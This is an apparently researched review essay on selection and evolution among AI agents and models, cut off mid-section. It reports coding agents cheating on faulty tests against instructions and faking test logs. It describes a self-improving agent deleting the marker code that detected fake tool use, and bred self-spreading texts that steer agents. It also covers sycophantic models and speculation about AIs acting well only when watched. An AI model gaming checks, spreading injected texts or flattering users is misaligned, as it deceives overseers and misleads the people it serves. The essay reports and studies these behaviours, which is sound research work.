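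Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the experiment cannot separate the effect of this leaning from the effect of selection, because it has no control in which agents survive at random. The agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so newcomers could work out a better strategy by reasoning. The donor game shows that a cooperative norm can build up over generations, but not how much of the increase selection caused.

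In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Claude's agents used this punishment in 0.06% of encounters and became richer on average. Gemini's agents used it in 14% and became poorer.

### Newer models and larger groups

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four newer models, although OpenAI's model had come last in the donor game. The study suggests that cooperation depends on a model's generation as well as its maker, but it used a different game, which could also explain the change in ranking.

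Large groups may be a more serious obstacle to cooperation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) let selfish and cooperative strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini compete in three games about shared resources. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate all three games and left the groups badly off. In groups of four, competition between groups partly rescued cooperation in two of the games. This fits evolutionary theory. Small groups differ more from one another by chance, so some consist mostly of cooperators and outperform the rest.

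Reputation is also harder to track in a large population. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) analyses when public gossip could support cooperation among agents that care only about their own payoff. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, gossip would help by raising *q*, the probability that an agent knows another's reputation.

Even a strong norm of cooperation among AI agents might do little for people, because rewarding agents for helping one another gives them no reason to help anyone outside the group. Vallinder and Hughes note that nobody would want AI agents to collude against humans.

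### Contagious cheating

Agents can pick up bad habits from one another too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it got its code past the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

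Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each of the study's 17 experiments before running it. The experiments used 20,111 agents from six models, with an agent counted once for each round it worked. About 80% of that total ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked a submission as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Further experiments with the same model varied what agents saw:

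| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| Only a sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the six models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

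Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because anything that makes cheating common in a network also gives more agents a cheating neighbour. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

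These results show a habit spreading between agents, but not evolving by selection. The experiments did not remove honest agents or give cheating agents more successors. Agents also wrote their own code instead of copying a teammate's, so they picked up a method, or the impression that cheating was allowed. The sentence about acceptance was enough to make 44% cheat even when there was no example to copy.

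The experiments did meet one condition for selection, because cheating code was more likely than honest code to be copied. The automatic check accepted code that cheated successfully and rejected correct code, and agents copied accepted cheats much more often than rejected ones. If this continued for many rounds, with different kinds of cheat competing, the kinds that spread best could replace the others, but Vaid did not test this.

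The habit would also have to last. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, and 39% of new agents cheated if their predecessor had seen the cheat accepted.

Warnings from honest agents could also spread through a team, and they worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for a cheat the system had accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

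### Texts bred to spread

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of selection. The researchers bred texts that lead an agent to adopt an idea or carry out an action, and then to pass the text on. A language model rewrote the candidates, and the researchers kept those that spread best among test agents. The researchers designed the fitness score, which included contagiousness.

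In the researchers' main test of long-distance spread, an agent carrying a text talks to one that has never seen it. The researchers then erase the conversation, so the text survives only if the second agent has saved it in its files. If it has, that agent talks to a new one. Some texts lasted through ten such steps but lost the belief they were supposed to carry. One about American dominance turned into advice about the computer systems the agents ran on. When the researchers also selected for keeping the belief intact, the texts came to include instructions to copy them word for word, because inaccurate copying destroyed their content.

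The researchers then let four of the texts run through 20 steps without breeding them further. A text could continue only if agents saved it in a form likely to spread again. Two of the four produced new versions that infected more agents than the original in a single conversation. Successful changes included softer wording and a growing list of agents that had passed the text on. No one chose these changes, so this is a small case of selection favouring texts that spread well. The conditions were artificial, though, because the researchers erased all other files between steps.

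A text can spread without infecting every agent it reaches. If each conversation infects a new agent with probability *p*, the text spreads when each carrier talks to more than 1/*p* new agents. Agents that had saved a text in their main instruction file passed it on 55% of the time, so two conversations each would be enough. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on 17% of the time, so they would need six.

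The models' training and instructions offered some protection. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, such as concern for whales, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all four texts that called for an action. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made Claude Haiku 4.5, a more susceptible model, almost immune. The researchers bred more than 150 texts to overcome this warning, but none spread beyond the first new agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku was without the warning, so a more capable model is not necessarily more resistant.

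### Persona prompts

Similar texts may already be spreading with help from chatbot users. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes a search through hundreds of Reddit accounts, many run by people posting on behalf of chatbot personas that claimed to be sentient. Lopez calls these "Spiral Personas" because they kept returning to spirals as a theme. They encouraged their users to promote certain interests, including "awakening" more such personas.

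*Persona Parasitology* calls the texts that carry the personas between users and models "seeds" and "spores". A chatbot writes one, its user posts it online, and another user pastes it into a chatbot, which may then adopt a similar persona. Lopez considers most relationships between users and these personas parasitic, but says that most do not involve psychosis and many are rather benign.

A reader's comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users may believe they are helping sentient beings in a precarious position, which would make their behaviour more like misguided altruism than parasitism. This is a fair objection to the word "parasitic", but the evolutionary argument still holds, because a prompt that people copy out of compassion would still spread by appealing to that compassion.

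Two personas may sound alike because their models have similar tendencies, even if neither descends from the other, which weakens their resemblance as evidence of copying. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed similar themes in the texts they bred, such as consciousness, persistence and resonance, but a language model produced these themes before any selection took place. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of newly written texts and 99% of bred ones, while the share that mentioned resonance fell from 29% to 22%. Most other models the researchers tried wrote in a similar style.

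Lopez's examples make it plausible that some prompts propagate themselves, but they can't show how often this happens or whether some versions outcompete others. To find out, researchers would need to trace which prompts people copied and compare the successful ones with the rest. *Persona Parasitology* likewise calls talk of parasites so far "fairly descriptive" and asks what the idea predicts.

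### What spread on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, left a public record that researchers could search for habits and prompts spreading among the agents. Agents there wrote manifestos about the end of humanity and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026).

People appear to have been behind much of the most famous content. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human prompting, because agents on the forum normally woke up at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap, so an agent that posted exactly every four hours would score 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign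 of human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

None of the six viral phenomena that Li examined clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four traced back to accounts with signs of human involvement, the platform's design encouraged another, and the last showed a mixed pattern. Li also cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. 404 Media reported that people could post directly as any agent.

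Timing is only an indirect measure of human influence, since an agent might post irregularly because it doesn't always find something to say. Timing did not correlate with the content of the posts or the characteristics of the agents' owners. Li's best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that agents with irregular timing tended to have attentive owners, which makes human prompting more likely but does not prove that the owners prompted particular posts.

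Papadopoulos and colleagues tested for self-propagation more directly by looking for texts that passed from one agent to a second and then to a third. After removing a large spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts and found roughly 2,000 meant to get other agents to spread something. In nearly every case, a few accounts had made most of the copies. One message was a request that agents post in a particular section of the forum and repeat the request in all their future posts. Some agents did post there, but activity soon died down when seven closely synchronised accounts stopped.

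Crustafarianism lasted a little longer after its main promoter slowed down. It had also attracted people's attention, and its installation command overwrote an agent's instruction file, so some of its spread did not depend on persuading agents.

Human involvement does not rule out self-propagation, because a text that gets people to copy it is still a replicator. But if one person posts the same message a thousand times, that doesn't show that anyone else has copied it. On Moltbook, messages reached many agents, but those agents rarely passed them on. When Papadopoulos and colleagues bred texts for a local imitation of the forum, ordinary posts never infected a second agent in the chain. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and those that reposted a text mixed it with ideas from elsewhere on the site.

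Agents on Moltbook also rarely replied to comments, which gave habits little chance to spread. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the forum may have been only a thin imitation of human interaction, although it allows that agents may socialise in unfamiliar ways.

Upvotes could still act as a form of selection if agents wrote more of whatever earned them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback did not lead agents to adapt, but *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes agents shifting their content towards patterns that received upvotes. If agents do adapt to upvotes, popular ideas could spread through the forum even if they contain no instruction to pass them on.

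## AI models selected by developers and markets

The decisions of the companies that build models and the people who use them affect AI much more than upvotes on a forum do. Developers train many versions of a model, release a few and withdraw the ones that disappoint. As demand for a successful model grows, its developer runs more copies of it on more computers. Later models also inherit from it, because developers reuse its design, training data and sometimes its outputs. People make most of these decisions, so the process resembles breeding. Researchers disagree about whether it will produce AI that is good for people.

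### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

The best-known case for pessimism comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It has four premises:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution.
2. Competition makes selection strong.
3. Selection favours selfish traits.
4. The mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature will not make AIs cooperate with people.

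Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them, and because a varied group of models usually makes fewer mistakes than any one model. Later systems will resemble earlier ones even if developers train each one from scratch, because developers reuse what worked before. Cheaper or more accurate systems will spread faster as customers adopt them and rivals imitate them.

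The argument depends more on the premise about competition. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that only tells its agent not to get caught. The second company's agent has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and goes unnoticed. Companies will also stop checking agents that have gone months without needing correction, because checking costs money.

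He cites the history of AI as evidence. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to deep learning, in which a program learns from data or practice, and accepted that they would not fully understand the results. This shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept disobedience, because disobedience usually makes a product worse.

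Selfish traits could spread in several ways. An AI that has become essential to a company's daily work is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An AI that gains influence and resources can also do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it. Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly enough to include an AI that takes over a person's job without knowing what a person is, and one that helps other AIs but not humans.

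He then considers the usual explanations for cooperation and argues that they will not protect people:

| Mechanism | How it produces cooperation | Why it may not protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Those who help others receive help in return, directly or through a good reputation | People will have little to offer AIs that are far more capable than they are |
| Kin selection | Helping relatives spreads shared genes | AIs have much more in common with one another than with people |
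| Group selection | Groups of cooperators outcompete other groups | Groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed ones |
| Moral reasoning | Intelligent agents work out how they ought to behave | There may be no moral truths to discover, they may not favour humans, or AIs may ignore them |

Hendrycks has more hope for incentives, an artificial conscience and institutions that restrain selfish AIs, although he finds flaws in each. His case against reciprocity depends on people having little to offer AIs, but for now people supply the computers and decide which models run on them. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpfulness likewise spreads only while AI needs human support.

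### Selfish traits and selfish motives

A trait that is selfish in the evolutionary sense need not come from a selfish motive. Parents may love their children for the children's sake, yet caring for them spreads the parents' genes. Conversely, a babysitter who works only for the money, and has fewer children as a result, helps spread somebody else's genes.

If people prefer to keep and copy AI systems that care about them, then caring about people makes a system more likely to be copied. Such caring counts as selfish in the evolutionary sense, and it is also what people want. Hendrycks says that an AI can behave selfishly without intending to, but he also concludes that the most influential AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". That conclusion is about motives, and it does not follow from a claim about copying success.

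An AI that did not care about people might still be selected by pretending to. It could behave well when people were watching and take advantage of them at other times, while an AI that really cared would pass up those opportunities. But this works only if the AI can tell when people are watching, and developers may catch clumsy pretenders before skilful ones appear. An AI that did care about people could still compete as hard as its rivals while its survival was at stake, then devote more resources to helping people once the competition eased.

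### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's conditions, which apply whether or not anyone chooses the survivors, to argue that AI will evolve. But his argument that the results will be selfish relies on examples such as lions and parasites, which evolved without anyone choosing. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding.

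They explain the difference with a framework that Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. It places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions describe how closely the population resembles a textbook case of natural selection. These dimensions include how accurately parents' traits pass to offspring, how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and how smooth the fitness landscape is. In a smooth landscape, small changes in design usually cause small changes in fitness.

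Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is some way from the textbook case of natural selection, mainly because people direct it. This is a reason to doubt predictions based on wild animals, but how closely a population fits the textbook case does not determine which traits will spread. To predict those traits, they turn to domestication.

Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models qualify more clearly. The developer of GPT-4 and GPT-5 decided what to build and when to release it, rather than leaving the models to compete in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to discard systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power, as breeders discard dogs that bite.

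Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The traits that evolve depend as much on what the breeder can detect as on what the breeder wants.

An AI might hide its selfishness to avoid being discarded. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument risks being circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. Natural selection would be responsible only if deception built up over many generations without developers managing to stop it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. But Ofria's Avida organisms had no motives and still evolved to behave differently when he tested them. Something similar could happen with AI if a trait that developers try to remove helps a model succeed after release.

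### Whether competition leaves developers a choice

Hendrycks anticipates the comparison with breeding, arguing that people who seem to be in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive. If a cautious developer refuses to build a profitable but selfish system, another may build it and take the market. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is natural selection, even though people make each decision.

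Boudry and Friederich respond by citing two industries in which competition did not reduce safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want to travel safely, and flying has become much safer. Legal settlements over the security failures behind the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation, and it causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

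They acknowledge that AI differs from both. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as losing its coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI can go wrong in countless ways. Developers also don't fully understand how their models work, but farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. The farmers' experiments sometimes went wrong, as when domesticated potatoes turned poisonous, but the plants did not become selfish.

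Aviation is a good precedent for harms that customers can see and want to avoid. A plane crash is public, it kills the airline's own passengers, and investigators usually find the cause. Competition gives much less protection if the harm builds up slowly or falls on someone other than the customer. Markets might remove some dangerous traits from AI while encouraging others.

### Why breeding AI may differ from breeding animals

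In their April 2026 paper in the journal PNAS, Müller and colleagues agree that it matters who controls reproduction. Their "breeder scenario" corresponds to domestication, while Tierra is an example of their "ecosystem scenario". They worry about a shift from breeding to an ecosystem, but they also think breeding AI is itself risky.

Their main reason is that animal breeders selected for traits that made little difference to human control, such as the colour of a sheep's wool or a cow's milk yield. Developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that allows people to control other species. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that a replicator can be dangerous without being intelligent. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

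Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are a poor comparison, however, because skill at chess does not help a program escape from a computer. An AI agent that writes software and manages servers is learning skills it could use to escape, and Pan and colleagues found that models with better general abilities were also better at copying themselves. Boudry's distinction between ability and desire still holds. Selection for intelligence makes it easier for humans to lose control of AI, but this does not show that such selection makes AI want control.

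Müller and colleagues also argue that nobody controls the breeding as a whole. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it, so hobbyists, companies and criminals all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues compare this to ecology rather than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of people bred dogs and crops without a central plan, and they produced many different breeds because they wanted different things. He argues that a variety of breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type.

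Thousands of independent choices can push AI models in the same direction if most people share a weakness, so having many independent choosers is reassuring only if their preferences differ.

The third argument is that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms then favour whatever holds users' attention, and criminals favour whatever gets past filters. Suppose a developer makes 10% fewer copies of a manipulative model than of an honest one, but users keep the manipulative one 20% more often. Users then keep 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as many copies of the manipulative model, so it becomes the more common of the two even though the developer selected against it.

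Boudry accepts that such traits may spread but denies that this is blind selection. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and he thinks it would be misleading to blame the harm on selfish cigarettes. He is right that the people responsible deserve the blame, but whether a harmful trait spreads through greed or by accident makes little difference to predicting which models will become common.

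According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Such control would be very hard to maintain over models with published weights, because developers cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

### The July 2026 exchange

Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary, which PNAS published with a reply in July 2026. He argued that AI was still domesticated and that the original paper overstated how close a dangerous kind of evolution was. In the longer essay behind the commentary, he also argued that deceptive behaviour currently reduces a model's fitness, because developers retrain models that show it.

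In their reply, Müller and colleagues objected that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour rather than their inner workings, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of a million, testers who try 100,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Over a billion conversations with the public, the same failure would happen about a thousand times.

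Boudry also points out in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always judged animals by their appearance and behaviour, because they knew nothing about genes. That is true, but a model's flaw is present in every copy, so it can endanger many more people than a single dog with a rare flaw.

Boudry also questions whether language models can deceive in the biological sense. A moth's misleading wing markings help its genes to spread, but he argues that a language model's future copies don't depend on how successfully it deceives people. In his view, what looks like deception is imitation of the human writing on which developers trained the model.

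Selection may not favour misleading answers within a single conversation, but it could across a series of models. Developers use users' ratings to train and choose later versions. If misleading answers get better ratings, the next model is likely to give more of them, even though the current one has no desires and gains nothing from giving them.

The two sides also differ on how to act under uncertainty. Boudry objects to the precautionary principle because it tends to leave out the harm of doing without a technology. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, although he argues that the vaccine prevented more clots than it caused. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special caution.

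Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, tried to make the debate more practical. They point out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem unless they can tell when a system has moved from one to the other. They propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist
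- whether it can change them, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning
- whether something selects among the versions, such as benchmarks, engagement or sales
- whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots

Developers of powerful agents would keep records of each system's ancestry, much as breeders keep pedigrees. Before release, they would have to show that an agent could not rent computing power or deploy itself without supervision, and that it passed shutdown tests. These requirements are described as thresholds, but most are simple prohibitions, and they don't specify how much persistence or variation would be too much.

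The requirements would also do little about harmful traits that spread through ordinary commercial use. A chatbot that never copies itself could meet every requirement while its developer used customers' ratings to make each version more flattering than the last.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a good test of these arguments because users can reward it, developers can measure it, and researchers have studied its effects. In 2023 Hendrycks warned that training on human approval could produce it, because people reward what they believe is true, even when they are wrong. Boudry also mentions sycophancy, but as a sign of how thoroughly developers have tamed their models.

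Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed such judgements and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and automated scoring models trained on their judgements sometimes gave the sycophantic answer a higher score.

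In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, so the company released it. After three days of growing complaints, OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

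This case involved both parts of Price's equation. Training on ratings changed the model directly, which falls under the part that covers everything except selection. The trial then selected the new, flattering version over the old one. The withdrawal supports Boudry's view that developers remove traits they dislike. But they were reacting to an extreme case that users noticed and mocked, and milder flattery is easier to miss.

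Flattery can also spread along with a trait that people have good reason to want, such as warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five models to give warmer answers. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. Customers who chose a model for its friendliness could therefore get a less truthful one, much as Pilgrim and colleagues' agents became less accurate when the market rewarded short answers.

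### What people choose and what is good for them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that people prefer sycophantic models and that this can harm them. Cheng and colleagues compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions about 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone.

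In three further experiments with about 2,400 participants, the researchers tested the effects of such advice. Some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

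Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them over ones that challenged them. After a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot, their views were more extreme and they felt more certain of them. They tended to regard the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as biased. They may have partly been avoiding contradiction, so these results don't show that people would choose flattery over a polite and balanced answer.

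These studies measured short conversations and what people said they would do, not years of use. Still, they show how a trait can be both popular and harmful. Users judge an answer when they read it, before they see the results of following it, and some of the harm falls on other people, such as a friend who never gets an apology. Unlike airline passengers, who would notice a crash, people who think a flattering chatbot is unbiased have no reason to switch.

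A small preference can have a large effect if it continues. Suppose half of all models flatter and half are candid, and people comparing the two kinds choose the flattering one 55% of the time. If developers copy models in proportion to these choices, each flattering model gets 55/45 = 1.22 times as many copies per round as each candid one. The flattering models' share rises to 73% after five rounds and 88% after ten. To cancel this advantage, developers would have to make about 18% fewer copies of flattering models than they would by following users' choices.

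Developers can select against sycophancy if they want to. After the April update, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could in future block its release. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. At the same time, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Many users protested. Some complained that GPT-5 was cold, and others said they had lost a favourite writing partner or a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. Hendrycks had predicted in 2023 that people would become attached to charming AIs and be outraged at suggestions to destroy them.

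The protest shows that users' affection can keep a model in service after its developer has decided to replace it. It also led OpenAI to make the successor, GPT-5, warmer about a week later, though OpenAI reported that its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. The protest doesn't clearly show whether users wanted flattery, because they also missed GPT-4o's style and resented losing it without warning.

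OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said that by then only about 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right that people still control which models survive, but Hendrycks was also right that competition for users can reward a trait that harms those users, even if the model doesn't want anything. Domestication protects people from such a trait only if somebody measures the harm and is willing to give up some popularity to prevent it.

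### Humans and AI as a single unit of selection

So far, models have competed with one another, and people have chosen among them. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that selection could instead act on humans and AI together. As the two come to depend on each other, they might function as one evolutionary individual, much as two ancient microbes merged to form the complex cells of animals and plants.

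Rainey had described the conditions in 2023, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. People and their AI devices would have to keep changing in response to each other, in ways that affected their fitness, and parents would have to pass the relationship on to their children. He argued that parents could do this quite simply, by copying the contents of their own AI devices to their children's devices.

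Such inheritance would make an AI's survival depend on the people it served. Biologists expect a parasite that passes only from parent to child to become milder, because it cannot outlast the families it harms. Similarly, a family's AI that ruined its owners' relationships might leave fewer copies than one that gave them honest advice.

However, selection on these partnerships would favour whatever led to more surviving children, which would not necessarily make anyone happier. It would also be slow, because a human generation takes 25 to 30 years. Companies also replace their models for all customers at once. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 21 months, too short for parents to pass it on to their children.

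## AI systems that design their successors

An AI system that writes code can also write the next version of itself. Mutations in Tierra and Avida were random, and many broke the program. A system that can read its own code and its test results can aim its changes at a particular weakness, so the parent influences which variants exist. People can still decide which of those variants design successors.

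### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Real AI systems cannot produce such proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system lets coding agents rewrite themselves and scores each new version on programming problems.

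Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which contains its prompts, tools and working methods. The model never changes, so the replicator is the code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A second language model reads the record of a problem that the parent failed to solve and proposes one general improvement.
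3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and up to 190 more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is its number of working children. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets almost the same, 0.047.

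After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included replacing a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Later systems have scored higher, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one that reached 78.3% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench, though with a different model.

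The researchers also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed:

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench |
|---|---|
| Full system | 50% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% |
| The first agent writes all the changes | 39% |
| Only the latest working agent stays in the archive | 23% |

Keeping weaker agents helped because some of them had better descendants. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, much as some lineages in Avida reached EQU through a harmful mutation. Directed changes also failed often. Only 51% of new agents could still edit code, although this was better than the 32.5% when the first agent wrote all the changes.

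### Who sets the fitness

The researchers set the criteria for fitness in this system. They chose the benchmarks and wrote the formula for picking parents, and the agents could not edit either. This is a breeder scenario with automated selection.

In a later version, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents could rewrite the procedure they used to come up with improvements, which had been fixed before. Some agents began to keep records of which changes had worked. The researchers then took agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them design agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the best agents they designed typically scored 0.63. The original agent's best designs typically scored zero, partly because they didn't give answers in the required format.

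In a pilot experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was initially random. Their rules led to an average score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own formula, but these differences could be due to chance. The agents had some influence over their own fitness, although people still chose the tests used for scoring.

### An agent that removed the evidence

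*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes agents that claimed to have tested their code when they had not. The model wrote a fake log showing that all the tests had passed. The log then became part of the text the model was working from, so it continued as if its code had passed.

The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a way to stop the model from imitating tool use. They had the software insert markers whenever an agent actually used a tool. An agent lost points if the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, because that meant the model was only imitating a tool. One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 after two rewrites in its lineage. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the checker found no fakes, but the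 problem remained. Another agent that didn't cheat scored lower, at 1.67.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. They caught this case by reading the agent's changes.

The main experiment also made cheating possible, because the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests. The researchers found no agent that had stored the answers. The best agent from SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, so its improvement did not come only from knowing the SWE-bench tests.

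### Programs on an infinite tree

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, but Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, modelled mathematically what would happen if AI systems kept designing their successors indefinitely. Standard models of evolution assume small, random mutations that later mutations can reverse, so a population tends to settle into a balance between mutation and selection. An AI system, however, might design a successor very different from itself, and later generations might never return to the old design.

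Harris therefore arranges all possible programs on an infinite tree, where branches lead from each program to the successors it might design. Two quantities determine what happens:

- The design probability *Q* is the chance that a program designs a particular successor. It belongs to the program, because it follows from the program's code, and people cannot set it.
- The fitness *f* is the amount of computing resources that people allot to a program's descendants.

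If 100 copies of a program have a fitness of 1.2, and the program designs successor A with probability 0.75 and successor B with probability 0.25, the next generation has, on average, 90 copies of A and 30 of B. Even an exact copy of the parent counts as a new point on the tree, so the population moves outward every generation and never returns to an earlier point.

### The lineage exponent

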